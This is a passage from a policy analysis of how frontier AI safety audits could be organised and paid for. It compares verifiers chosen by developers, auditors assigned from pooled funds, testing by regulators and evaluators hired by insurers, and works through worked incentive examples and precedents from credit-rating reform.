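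In the model, if skipping safety doubles a company's speed and the prize is large, companies as a group do better with safe development once the risk of disaster exceeds 50%. Competition leads them to develop safely only when the risk exceeds about 83%. Between those two levels, an auditor that is good at catching unsafe companies and slowing them down can lead them all to develop safely. The 50% threshold counts only the companies' own payoffs, so including harm to bystanders would justify intervention at lower risks.

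In Bova et al.'s model, the government wants to reward careful auditors but cannot tell which they are. If it pays every auditor the same amount, the careless ones remain more profitable because their costs are lower. Paying auditors for each violation they catch also fails. Companies that face a careful auditor behave safely, so the auditor finds no violations, earns no reward and cannot recover the cost of its methods. Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor unless the government finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

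If, for example, careful work costs an extra 1 million euros per client and the government has a 25% chance of discovering a missed violation, the payment must exceed 4 million euros. Otherwise, a careless auditor saves more than it expects to lose. In a market without subsidies, the profit from holding a licence could replace the payment, since a lax auditor would lose that profit. But licensed work would then have to be very profitable, and competition on price drives profits down. A government might have to limit the number of licences or set a minimum fee, which would give up some of the benefits of competition.

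Bova et al. conclude that, when the risks are uncertain, private auditors reduce risk with less needless delay than a government that regulates companies directly. The government still needs a strong capacity to monitor the market, they say, and rewards for auditors work less well when there are only about ten AI companies. But their model gives little support to letting companies choose their auditors, because it matches each company with an auditor and so leaves out the possibility of shopping for a lenient one. The company decides only how safe to be.

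### The safeguards and the reasoning behind them

Defenders of audits paid for by the company rely on rules that weaken particular links between the auditor's verdict and its income. In the earlier example, reporting a breach cost the auditor 2 million euros on average, so the penalty for leniency had to exceed 40 million.

A ban on contingent fees removes an immediate and certain reward for leniency. If half of that auditor's yearly fee of 2 million depended on a clean verdict, an honest negative verdict would cost it another 1 million, and the penalty would have to exceed 60 million to deter leniency. The ban cannot remove the client's power to renew the contract, which works much like a delayed contingent fee.

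Bans on cross-ownership, where the auditor owns shares in the client or the reverse, follow the same logic, because an auditor with shares loses money when its report lowers their price. In AI the problem extends to staff, since many people with the right skills have worked for a developer and may still own shares in it. Ball suggests making them sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the verifier's board, or capping the proportion of staff who come from industry. Each rule makes it harder to hire the experts his argument depends on.

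Limiting the share of income an auditor can earn from any one client protects its ability to drop a client. Under a 15% limit, an auditor needs at least seven clients and can survive losing any one of them. Financial auditors can easily find seven because their market has thousands of clients, but a verifier that specialises in the few frontier AI developers might never find that many.

Appointment by independent directors takes the choice away from the managers whose conduct the auditor will judge. These directors are supposed to have no stake in hiding the managers' mistakes, but they owe their position to shareholders. Shareholders want to know the truth about the accounts in a financial audit, whereas a strict verdict in a safety audit may cost them money to protect strangers, so even a conscientious director might prefer a lenient auditor.

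If the auditor must send its report to the regulator and the company at the same time, the company cannot press for softer wording first. Dismissing the auditor also becomes less useful, because a new auditor cannot take back what the regulator has already read. The company can still dismiss the auditor as a warning to the next one, and an auditor that fears dismissal may soften the report before anyone sees it. The regulator would also receive any factual errors uncorrected, so the rule should let the company attach a reply.

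Withdrawing a dishonest auditor's licence ensures that it loses its other clients. DeAngelo assumed that clients would leave once the dishonesty came to light, but those who hired the auditor for its leniency would not want to.

Liability lets people harmed by a careless audit claim money from the auditor, which gives auditors a reason to protect people who did not hire them. In AI, nobody has settled who pays when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm, and Fathom warns that open-ended liability keeps evaluators out of the market. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, proposes that professional bodies require AI assurers to carry liability insurance once insurers offer enough of it. Insurance helps ensure that victims are compensated, but it weakens auditors' incentive to be careful unless careless auditors pay higher premiums.

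Rotation shortens the time over which an auditor profits from a client. It also brings in a firm with no past verdicts of its own to defend, and the old firm knows that a competitor will soon see its work. If that raised the chance of being caught from 5% to 10%, the penalty needed in the example would halve to 20 million. But each change repeats the cost of learning about the client, and a young field may have few qualified firms to rotate through.

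### Leniency and the missing expertise

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the main objection to licensed verifiers, that developers would typically select and pay them, as in any company-pays audit. Competition can worsen this conflict of interest, because a verifier can win clients by offering a better test or an easier pass, and a company that buys an audit only because the law requires it may prefer the easier pass.

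Licensing is meant to set a minimum standard for competing verifiers. To enforce it, officials must be able to tell a strict verifier from a lax one, but the case for private verifiers started from the claim that government lacks such expertise. Delegation could even worsen the shortage. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, worries that oversight capacity could atrophy under Ball's plan.

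Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still need technical experts and adequate funding. They treat the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning, since the American aviation regulator had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems and lacked the money to supervise it properly. But they argue that supervising private regulators is a smaller job than supervising an industry. Government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and it could compare their results. It would also get help from competitors eager to expose a rival that cheats.

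This reply is strong where failures are common and easy to count. If cars under one private regulator crash twice as often as cars under another, officials can see that something is wrong without understanding the software. The reply is much weaker for rare disasters. If lax oversight meant a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, a lax verifier would still have a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, so its record would probably look the same as a strict verifier's. Officials would then have to judge the verifiers' methods, which takes the expertise this approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

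The saving in work also disappears when there are about as many verifiers as developers. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market. Verifiers also can't be relied on to report lenient rivals, because doing so may scare off the clients they hope to win.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes building the missing expertise outside the civil service. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to final government approval, and accredit AI auditors. It could also fine them and withdraw their accreditation. This would avoid slow public hiring, and it could work if the body inspected audits itself and did not depend on auditors or developers for its income. It would also mean no longer relying on the market to largely police itself.

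Fathom has moved somewhat towards its critics. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* faults an OpenAI proposal for letting developers hire their own auditor without a government-licensed corps of evaluators or rules on the evaluators' financial independence. Fathom wants verification to be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and it says a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary part better. A developer that volunteers usually wants to convince a court, an insurer or a customer, so it needs a verifier they will believe. A legal requirement also covers developers with nobody to convince, who have every reason to look for the easiest audit to pass.

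## The case for assigned auditors and pooled fees

The direct way to stop a company from looking for an easy audit is to let someone else pick the auditor. Supporters of this approach want a public body or an independent fund to appoint the auditor. Many also want the fee paid from a common pool, so that the auditor doesn't depend on the company it judges for its appointment or income. Even lawmakers who favour private auditors see the problem. Assembly member Bauer-Kahan, who was behind the two laws on AI auditors that California's governor signed in September 2026, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

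Licensing works only if officials can tell a strict auditor from a lax one. Assignment depends less on that ability, because an auditor that cannot lose a client by being honest has little reason to be lenient, even if officials seldom catch false reports. But an auditor with a guaranteed appointment can still save money by looking less closely.

### Choosing and paying are separate

Reformers often change both who chooses the auditor and who pays, as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did, but a law can change either one alone. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can order an outside expert to review a firm, appoint the expert itself, and still make the firm pay. Companies in South Korea likewise pay auditors whom the regulator has designated for them.

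Fees could also be pooled without assigning auditors. For example, a common fund could give every developer a voucher for a fixed sum to spend on any licensed auditor. Auditors would still face the threat of dismissal, as they would under any pooled fund that lets companies choose their auditors.

If auditors are assigned but fees are not pooled, the company can still apply smaller kinds of pressure, such as disputing invoices or refusing to pay for extra hours when the auditor wants to follow up a suspicion. Assignment therefore matters more to the auditor's independence, and pooling mainly protects the amount of work the auditor can do.

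### The plan to assign credit-rating agencies

The best-known American plan for assignment concerned credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Issuers of structured products, which are securities backed by pools of mortgages or other loans, chose and paid the agencies that rated those products. After the 2008 financial crisis, Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed that issuers keep paying but no longer choose the agency. The Senate passed their plan in May 2010.

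The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reprints the text, which told the SEC to create a board with a majority of investors and at least one member each from the issuers and the agencies. An issuer that wanted a first rating for a product had to ask the board, which would choose an agency by lottery, rotation or some other method. The board could not consider which agency the issuer preferred. The chosen agency could refuse if it explained why in writing. The issuer paid the agency a reasonable fee. Each year the board would compare the agencies' ratings with how the products had performed, and the better agencies could receive more work. Issuers could still buy additional ratings from anyone.

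The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, replaced this plan with a study, which the SEC had two years to deliver to Congress. After that, the SEC had to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", with no deadline, and to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one.

SEC staff wrote the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, which appeared in December 2012, almost five months late. The Commission took no view on its findings. The staff had 32 comment letters, six from rating agencies, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. They described three options, which the law firm Orrick lists as assignment, a stronger version of an existing disclosure rule, and other ways of paying agencies. They recommended only that the SEC hold a roundtable.

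The staff doubted that assignment would end rating shopping, because issuers could still buy extra ratings. They also feared that some agencies would not apply to the board, and that the market might not change even if most did. These doubts are largely about extra ratings. An agency could stay out of the system and support itself by selling them, and an issuer could advertise them alongside a poor rating from the assigned agency. A law could close this loophole by giving legal effect only to the assigned rating, although investors might still consider the others.

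Industry groups raised further objections. The American Securitization Forum (2013), a trade group whose members included issuers, investors and rating agencies, argued that investors would take the board's choice as a government endorsement. It also said that agencies would copy whatever methods the board scored well, and that issuers sometimes reject an agency because of its contract terms or the quality of its staff. The Financial Services Roundtable, another industry group, called the system "costly, imperfect, and untested". CEPR (2013), a think tank, answered the endorsement argument by noting that the government already decides which agencies' ratings count.

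The Forum preferred to strengthen the disclosure rule, Rule 17g-5. Under this rule, whoever arranges a product must give other rating agencies the same data it gives the agency it hires, so that an unhired agency can expose an inflated rating. Dayen (2013), in *SEC Convenes Foot-Dragging Roundtable on Rating Agency Reform*, reports that no unhired agency had issued a rating in the rule's first two years. The Forum conceded that unhired agencies had little incentive to work unpaid and might be sued over their ratings. This counts against any audit regime that relies on competitors to check each other for free.

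The roundtable took place in May 2013 and led to no proposal, rule or vote, as InvestmentNews complained in *Time to act on credit ratings agencies* (2013). One panellist, writing in mathbabe's *Mr. Ratings Reformer Goes to Washington* (2013), blamed the lack of organised support and believed that 20 well-argued letters from academics and industry veterans would have produced a very different outcome. The wording of the law probably mattered at least as much, because it let the SEC postpone a decision indefinitely. The duty still stood in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), but the SEC has never set up the system. Because the plan was never tried, its history shows how hard assignment is to pass but gives little evidence of how well it would work.

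### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors in place of the developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would then run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would need good internal security and a track record in red-teaming. They would change companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

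Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In mid-2025 they estimated the capital spending of top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion each, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. They compare these contributions with the average audit fee of a large American listed company.

Spending has since grown sharply. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, reports that the four companies planned to spend about 725 billion dollars in 2026, up from 410 billion in 2025. At 0.05%, they would pay about 363 million dollars, or 91 million each on average, compared with 205 million in total for 2025. Amazon later raised its plan to about 220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026),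 so it alone would owe about 110 million. These are upper limits, because the totals include spending unrelated to general-purpose AI.

Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to grow with the pace of AI development, but a levy on the companies' spending makes it grow with construction. Its income would have risen by 77% in a year when the number of developers to audit hardly changed. If five audits at 20 million dollars each were enough, a rate of about 0.014% on the four companies' spending would pay for them. Setting the budget first and calculating the rate from it would be safer.

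The base also misses developers that own few data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, so the cloud companies would pay for most of the audits unless the fund counted rent as well.

### A compulsory fund for verifiers

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for pooled fees, which would make payment compulsory. Two of the four co-authors, including Chowdhury, work at Humane Intelligence, which could win work under such a scheme.

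The first step is to separate the payer from the evaluator. One body decides which organisations qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs) and reviews their work. A fund administrator collects the money and selects, assigns and pays the IVOs. The administrator sits within the first body but has its own governors, who may not come from the developers or the IVOs. It does not see the findings, because they might influence whom it appoints next.

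Kalkar and colleagues draw lessons from five existing funding arrangements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), America's audit regulator, is funded by compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers. In Britain, financial firms pay for the expert reviews described above. Meta put 130 million dollars into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust. Clothing brands join the International Accord on factory safety voluntarily and pay on a sliding scale. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is funded by both the American government and carmakers and excludes its funders from project reviews.

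None of the five examples is a common fund that pays for mandatory audits of the companies that pay into it. The PCAOB comes closest, but its fees pay for the supervision of auditors, and listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The examples therefore support collecting a levy better than they support the plan as a whole.

A law would require developers to pay in advance and give the administrator power to collect unpaid fees. It would also need rules for reserves, refunds and insolvency. A public body would approve the budget and the fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, and an independent auditor would check the fund's accounts every year. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should bear the cost because they profit from the risk and know the most about it. They cite the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the US government's review of new medicines.

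The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

1. The core account pays for ordinary evaluations.
2. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, retesting after corrections and work on incidents. Neither the developers nor the original evaluators can veto its use.
3. Grants pay for shared methods, training and new entrants.
4. A reporting account pays for publishing combined results.
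5. An administration account covers assignments, security, appeals and financial audits.

Kalkar and colleagues put no figures on these accounts. The reserve deserves the most attention because it would pay for back-checks, and the plan has few other ways to detect poor work by an evaluator with a secure appointment.

To win an assignment, an IVO submits a plan that states what it will test, how, and what evidence it needs. A committee judges expertise, staffing and security, then compares prices only among the bids that pass. If several qualify, the committee rotates the work or holds a competition. The administrator pays when the IVO reaches agreed milestones, such as delivering a package of evidence that others can inspect. An IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

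The committee also considers earlier quality reviews, so IVOs have a reason to please the reviewers, who might mostly value an absence of complaints.

### Qualifications, conflicts and the draw

An assigning body first needs a list of qualified auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving each auditor only for particular kinds of work, so that an evaluator of classroom software could not audit a model's hacking abilities. They warn that the current pool is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors.

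Screening for conflicts of interest shrinks the pool further. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that organisations working inside a developer may not be owned or governed by it, have other significant business with it, or accept pay that depends on their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer they audit, but would only require disclosure from the rest of the team. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who owns shares directly or has an immediate family member who does.

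These rules can miss money from other sources. Transluce, an American non-profit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. The Forum's three conditions do not forbid this, but a careful assigning body might still choose not to assign Transluce to audit Anthropic.

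In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members share funders and staff with the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he finds gaps in the Forum's longer standard, including on recent jobs, pending job offers and donors' stakes in AI companies, and says the standard cannot address evaluators' fear of losing future access. Assigning evaluators would largely remove that fear, because the developer would no longer decide which evaluators return. It would not address job offers, which need a separate cooling-off rule.

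Once the list is ready, the body can draw names at random or match each auditor to a developer. With a random draw, nobody can lobby for an assignment, and an auditor cannot improve its chances by pleasing officials. The assigning body may have interests of its own, so this protection matters. The American Securitization Forum recalled that officials attacked a rating agency after it downgraded the United States in August 2011, and that the government later sued it. The lawsuit concerned older ratings, so the episode does not prove retaliation, but an auditor whose work depended on officials could easily see it that way.

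But a lottery ignores skill and capacity. In 2011, eight agencies were registered to rate asset-backed securities, and the SEC estimated that the three largest had produced 94% of outstanding structured ratings. An equal lottery among the eight would have sent 62.5% of first ratings to the five small agencies. The Senate's plan therefore let the board weigh technical capacity and past performance. A sensible compromise is to screen auditors strictly for competence in the developer's main risks and then choose at random from those who pass.

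The length of the appointment involves a similar compromise. Suppose a new auditor spends an extra 3 million dollars learning how a developer works. If a new auditor is drawn every year, that cost recurs each time. A three-year term reduces it to an average of 1 million a year, and a six-year term to half a million, so three years is enough to achieve most of the saving. If the developer can neither end the term early nor extend it, the auditor has no reason to try to please it.

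An unlimited right to object would defeat the purpose of assigning auditors, because a developer that can reject two auditors out of three has in effect chosen the third. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a developer can challenge an assignment only over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. An arbitrator settles disputes about access to information, and a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work reviews contested findings.

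### Who should bear the levy

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, so this invented example has five developers. Developers A and B belong to cloud companies and own large data centres. C and D rent their computing power and sell a lot of AI services, while E is small. Together they need 200,000 hours of audit work a year, which costs 80 million dollars at 400 dollars an hour. The fund's other accounts bring the total to 100 million dollars. The table divides this total, in millions of dollars, by each developer's share of each of four possible bases.

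| Developer | Revenue from AI | Capital spending on AI | Training compute | Hours of audit work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| C | 45 | 6 | 30 | 25 |
| D | 23 | 3 | 24 | 20 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 6 | 10 |

A levy on revenue charges the most to those who earn the most from AI, so E pays 2 million dollars for an audit that costs 8 million. That protects small developers, but it undercharges a developer that builds a dangerous model before selling anything. A cloud company would have to separate its AI revenue from the rest, and could dispute the split. A revenue levy also works like a sales tax, so customers would probably bear part of it through higher prices.

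If fees are based on capital spending, A and B pay 90% of the bill, including most of the cost of auditing their competitors C and D. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a closer guide to what the model can do. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less compute, and the fund would depend on figures that only the developers hold.

Billing by hours of audit work matches each developer's fee to the cost of its audit, but it gives the developer a good reason to dispute extra work when the auditor finds something suspicious. If the auditor wants 10,000 more hours at C, C pays the full extra cost of 4 million dollars, compared with 1.2 million under the compute levy. Kalkar and colleagues' workload bands avoid much of this problem because they set the fee in advance from the expected complexity of the audit. The reserve could then pay for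 unexpected work. For a handful of developers, workload bands combined with the reserve seem the best of these options.

### Drawing from three auditors

Suppose three auditors qualify, each with the staff for two audits a year. C's most serious risk is that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Auditor 1 specialises in biology and would have an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw in C's safeguards. Auditor 2, a cybersecurity firm, would have a 50% chance, and Auditor 3, a generalist, 40%.

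A matching committee would send Auditor 1 to C. An equal draw among the three auditors gives an average chance of 57%. Now suppose a third of Auditor 1's income comes from donations by C's employees, so the fund rules it out. The draw is then between Auditors 2 and 3, and the average chance falls to 45%. Together, the conflict rule and the draw lower the chance by 35 percentage points compared with the best match.

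This large loss would count against assignment only if C would have hired the specialist and the specialist would have reported what it found. Assume that assigned auditors report every flaw they find. If C hires and pays Auditor 1 directly, the audit does better than the draw only when Auditor 1 reports more than 56% of the flaws it finds. If C just wants to pass, it will hire Auditor 3, whose chance of finding the flaw is at most 40%. The draw therefore catches fewer flaws than company-paid audits at careful developers and more at careless ones.

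An auditor can recover some of the lost expertise by bringing in specialist subcontractors, which Kalkar and colleagues would allow as long as the auditor remained responsible for the result. If biologists without ties to C raised Auditor 2's chance from 50% to 70%, the gap between Auditor 2 and the specialist would shrink to 10 points.

A small pool also makes it harder to discipline auditors. The three auditors can carry out six audits, and five developers need one each. If the oversight body suspends Auditor 3, the other two can do only four, and one developer goes unaudited. The body might keep a bad auditor on the list to avoid this. Funding new auditors would help in the long run, but until they arrive the regulator would need its own staff to do the remaining audits.

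### Cost, free riding and control of the fund

A fund has less reason to watch audit fees than a company paying its own auditor, because the fund spends other people's money. An assigned auditor could pad its hours, and developers would have little power to stop it. The American Securitization Forum added that new agencies could no longer win work by charging less. Competitive bids solve part of the problem, since the fund can reject an inflated plan before work starts. A fixed fee schedule controls the total more firmly, but an auditor on a fixed fee earns more by working less. Either way, the fund needs staff who know how long a good audit takes. That adds a real but tolerable cost when the sums are about 100 million dollars and the companies spend hundreds of billions.

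Free riding is a bigger problem for Koivula and Tlaie's plan, which relies on companies joining voluntarily. If D and E refused to pay under the compute levy, A, B and C would each have to pay 43% more to keep the budget at 100 million dollars. If the fund stopped auditing D and E instead, companies could avoid an audit by refusing to pay. A compulsory levy solves both problems, but it still lets a careless developer pass the cost of its repeat audits to the others. The fund could bill that developer for retesting, as long as a different auditor does the work. Otherwise, the first auditor would profit from finding failures.

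Competitors that pool money and agree on common auditors may also break antitrust law, for instance if they use the fund as a cover for coordinating product release dates. Koivula and Tlaie answer that an independent non-profit would manage the fund, as the Meridian Institute at first did for the AI Safety Fund, an industry fund for research. This reduces contact between competitors, but a levy imposed by law is a better defence because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than an agreement among themselves.

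Whoever controls the fund can also weaken every audit at once, whereas a company that hires its own auditor can weaken only its own audit. The Frontier Model Forum's role in Koivula and Tlaie's plan is therefore a weak point, because the founding members and the first money would come through an industry body. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses the same danger in proposals modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry ones, but critics worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors gradually acquire interests in the industry.

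Kalkar and colleagues propose a stricter rule that bars developers and IVOs from serving as governors, but they do not say who should govern instead. In the Senate's plan for credit ratings, investors were an obvious choice because they relied on the ratings and lost money when the ratings were wrong. An AI safety audit protects people who mostly have no connection to the developer or to each other, and no existing group clearly represents them.

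## The cases for regulator testing and for auditors hired by insurers

Two further designs try to supply the client that AI safety audits lack. In regulator testing, the client is the state, which pays through taxes or a levy. In the other design, the client is the insurer that would have to compensate victims if the developer's model caused harm.

### Testing by the state

When a regulator's own staff test a model, the profit at stake, *Q* in the earlier condition, is zero. The regulator may also have secret knowledge that a private auditor lacks. For example, a tester has to know which steps in building a biological weapon are hard to judge whether a model could help someone build one, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) adds that test results are dangerous because they can show how to misuse a model and might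 end up in the training data of later models.

A law can also give the regulator power to demand access, which matters as much as where its funding comes from. When Stein and colleagues wrote, government AI safety institutes were testing models under developers' voluntary commitments. A developer that can withdraw its cooperation can pressure the tester much as a client can pressure its auditor.

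The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science department, and the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so public budgets pay for both. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the Office buys technical help through public tenders. A contractor that wants to win the next tender has a reason to please the Office rather than the developer. Stein and colleagues expect this to encourage good work, but they warn that tendering is inflexible and that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also work as consultants. Public contracts therefore need the same limits on outside income that an assignment scheme needs.

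### Where public bodies already do the work

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, eight American ones and the EU's regime for large online platforms. They divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and examined how much public bodies take part.

They then rated how "critical" each audit is on four measures: how uncertain the risks are, how much harm outsiders could suffer, how costly it is to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They also rated how concentrated the market is, and found that public bodies do more where criticality and concentration are high. The table gives 3 points for each high rating, 2 for medium and 1 for low, and averages the five ratings.

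| Regime | Average rating | Public body's part in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.6 | All three steps |
| Airworthiness of aircraft | 2.6 | All three steps |
| Medical software | 2.0 | All three steps |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | All three steps |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 2.0 | Two steps |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 2.0 | Developing the rules |
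| Credit ratings of securities | 1.6 | Developing the rules |
| Radio devices | 1.6 | Developing the rules |
| Company accounts | 1.4 | Developing the rules |

The pattern holds at the top and bottom of the table but not in the middle, where four regimes with the same average divide the work in three different ways. Some of the ratings are also rough. Stein and colleagues based their rating of the harm that medical software could do on an entry about accidents with dangerous goods in the British government's risk register. They rated the harm high, although the entry's impact and likelihood would make it low on their own scale. With a low rating, medical software would average 1.6, the same as radio devices, which private auditors check.

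The row for online platforms shows another weakness. It lists the public body as having a part in all three steps, although the platforms choose and pay the auditors who write the yearly reports. A public body can therefore be heavily involved without choosing the auditor or paying for the audit. Stein and colleagues also say that they did not measure whether any regime works. They describe what governments tend to do and rely on theory for the claim that oversight works best when the auditor's strengths match the difficulties of the audit.

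They use the comparison to derive a rule for dividing the work. The first step is to ask whether an audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should carry it out. Auditors selected by the company are acceptable only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised. The next step is to ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. Private firms have the advantage when there are many audits and little sensitive information. The last step is to pick the type of auditor that fits both answers.

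For AI, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies and their appointed experts test for critical risks, especially where the tester must look inside the model or handle sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight would check the developer's security and how it manages risks, and could also run standard benchmarks, which need only ordinary user access.

Giving governance checks to private auditors is harder to defend after the first DSA audits. Those auditors were most lenient about how platforms manage their risks, partly because nobody had defined the duties. By the paper's own first step, auditors selected by the company should not do such work until the duties are defined.

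The rule also cannot settle a dispute about how dangerous AI is. Stein and colleagues give a range of possible average ratings for advanced AI, from 1.6, the same as radio devices, to 3.0, higher than nuclear plants. The rule therefore requires public testing if one already expects catastrophic risks, but people who don't expect them can use it to defend private audits.

In medicine, aviation and several other fields, public bodies learned from their access to companies, wrote clearer guidelines and then let private auditors do more. This suggests a government could start by testing frontier models itself and hand each test over to private auditors once it becomes routine.

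### Staff, pay and speed

Stein and colleagues estimate the staff needed in two ways, one of which compares AI with other industries. They count about 1,800 people who do audit work at the American aviation regulator, or 29 for every billion dollars of industry revenue. That ratio gives 600 to 900 people for an American generative AI industry worth 25 billion dollars in 2024, while the ratio for medical devices gives 100 to 200. They conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI proves as critical as these fields.

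Revenue is a poor guide to the demand for audits, just as capital spending was a poor basis for the levy. If AI revenue grew tenfold, the method would require ten times the staff even if the same few developers trained the same number of models. Stein and colleagues accept that the size of the industry does not necessarily match the demand for audits.

Their other estimate starts from the work itself and draws on answers from 11 people at AI developers, regulators, universities and non-profits. If AI proves highly critical, four kinds of test would each take 10 to 100 people for a month per model:

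- attempts by outside experts to make the model misbehave
- tests that draw out its dangerous abilities
- studies of how people interact with it
- studies of its effects on society

That is 40 to 400 months of work per model. If five developers each released two major models a year, a regulator would need 33 to 333 full-time testers. By contrast, documenting a developer's system for managing risk would take one or two people a month at most.

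At an assumed 300,000 dollars per tester, including overheads, these staff would cost 10 million to 100 million dollars a year. A government can afford that, but it may struggle to hire the people. Stein and colleagues consulted salary websites and found average pay of 150,000 to 182,000 dollars for a deep-learning engineer, compared with 113,000 to 128,000 for an aircraft engineer. The best AI specialists can probably earn much more. Technical specialists make up at least 70% of the relevant staff at the American regulators of aircraft and medical devices. The European Commission advertised 50 posts for enforcing the DSA, and Stein and colleagues count only about a fifth of them as technical.

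Demand is also uneven, because several developers may release models in the same month. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so that the regulator can call on them quickly. But this would bring back people who may have ties to developers, and the regulator would have to screen them as carefully as a fund screens its auditors.

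### Pressure on the regulator

Public testers do not depend on developers' fees, but they do depend on public budgets and may want to work in the industry later. Ronen (2006), in *A proposed corporate governance reform*, argues that governments give enforcement lower priority when they face wars or want to cut taxes. He adds that regulators want to stay employable after they leave office, which requires the goodwill of the industries they oversee. As examples of lobbying, he cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's decisions to drop a rule that would have made lawyers resign and report breaches of securities law, and to back away from barring auditors from planning tax shelters.

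Ronen was writing about regulators that supervise auditors, and he was arguing for his own private alternative, but the same motives could affect someone who tests AI models. Suppose a tester earns 100,000 dollars a year and hopes to earn 300,000 a year at a developer for the next five years, a total gain of one million dollars. If an honest but harsh report lowered the chance of getting that job by 10 percentage points, it would cost the tester 100,000 dollars on average, a year's pay. A cooling-off rule would reduce this temptation, but it would also put off some good applicants.

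A levy can protect the regulator's budget from yearly political bargaining, although levy-funded regulators have a mixed record. A levy does not protect against a government that wants a particular developer to succeed, perhaps because it uses the developer's models or sees the company as a national asset. This danger also exists with assigned auditors and pooled funds, but it is greatest when the government itself judges the developer. Publishing the results and having outsiders repeat some tests would help, except where the findings have to stay secret.

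A regulator that misses a serious flaw may lose its reputation, but it doesn't pay for the damage. The case for auditors hired by insurers starts from the idea that whoever judges the risk should also pay for the damage.

### A client that pays for mistakes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed in AI Frontiers in July 2026 that frontier AI developers be required to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and make sure that insurers could pay. The insurer would judge whether a model was safe, or hire an independent evaluator to do so, and the government would not need to.

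Premiums would depend on what the insurer could observe, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how the developer released its models. A new frontier training run or a public release of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) would trigger a fresh assessment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more. Unlike Ball's plan for licensed verifiers, this plan would not protect developers from lawsuits.

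Suppose a model has a 4% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. Ignoring overheads, a fair annual premium for covering that harm is $20 million. If a lenient evaluator puts the chance at 1%, the insurer charges $5 million and loses $15 million a year on average. A developer that had hired this evaluator would want to keep it, but an insurer that understands the loss will replace it, so the threat of dismissal encourages accuracy when the insurer does the hiring.

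But the developer still chooses the insurer. Weil answers that an insurer that charges too little for the risk loses money, and one that charges too much loses the client. This is true on average, but a lax insurer, like a lax verifier, can keep a clean record for years. The lax insurer in the example has about a two-in-three chance of going ten years without a claim, and its low premiums would attract more developers in the meantime.

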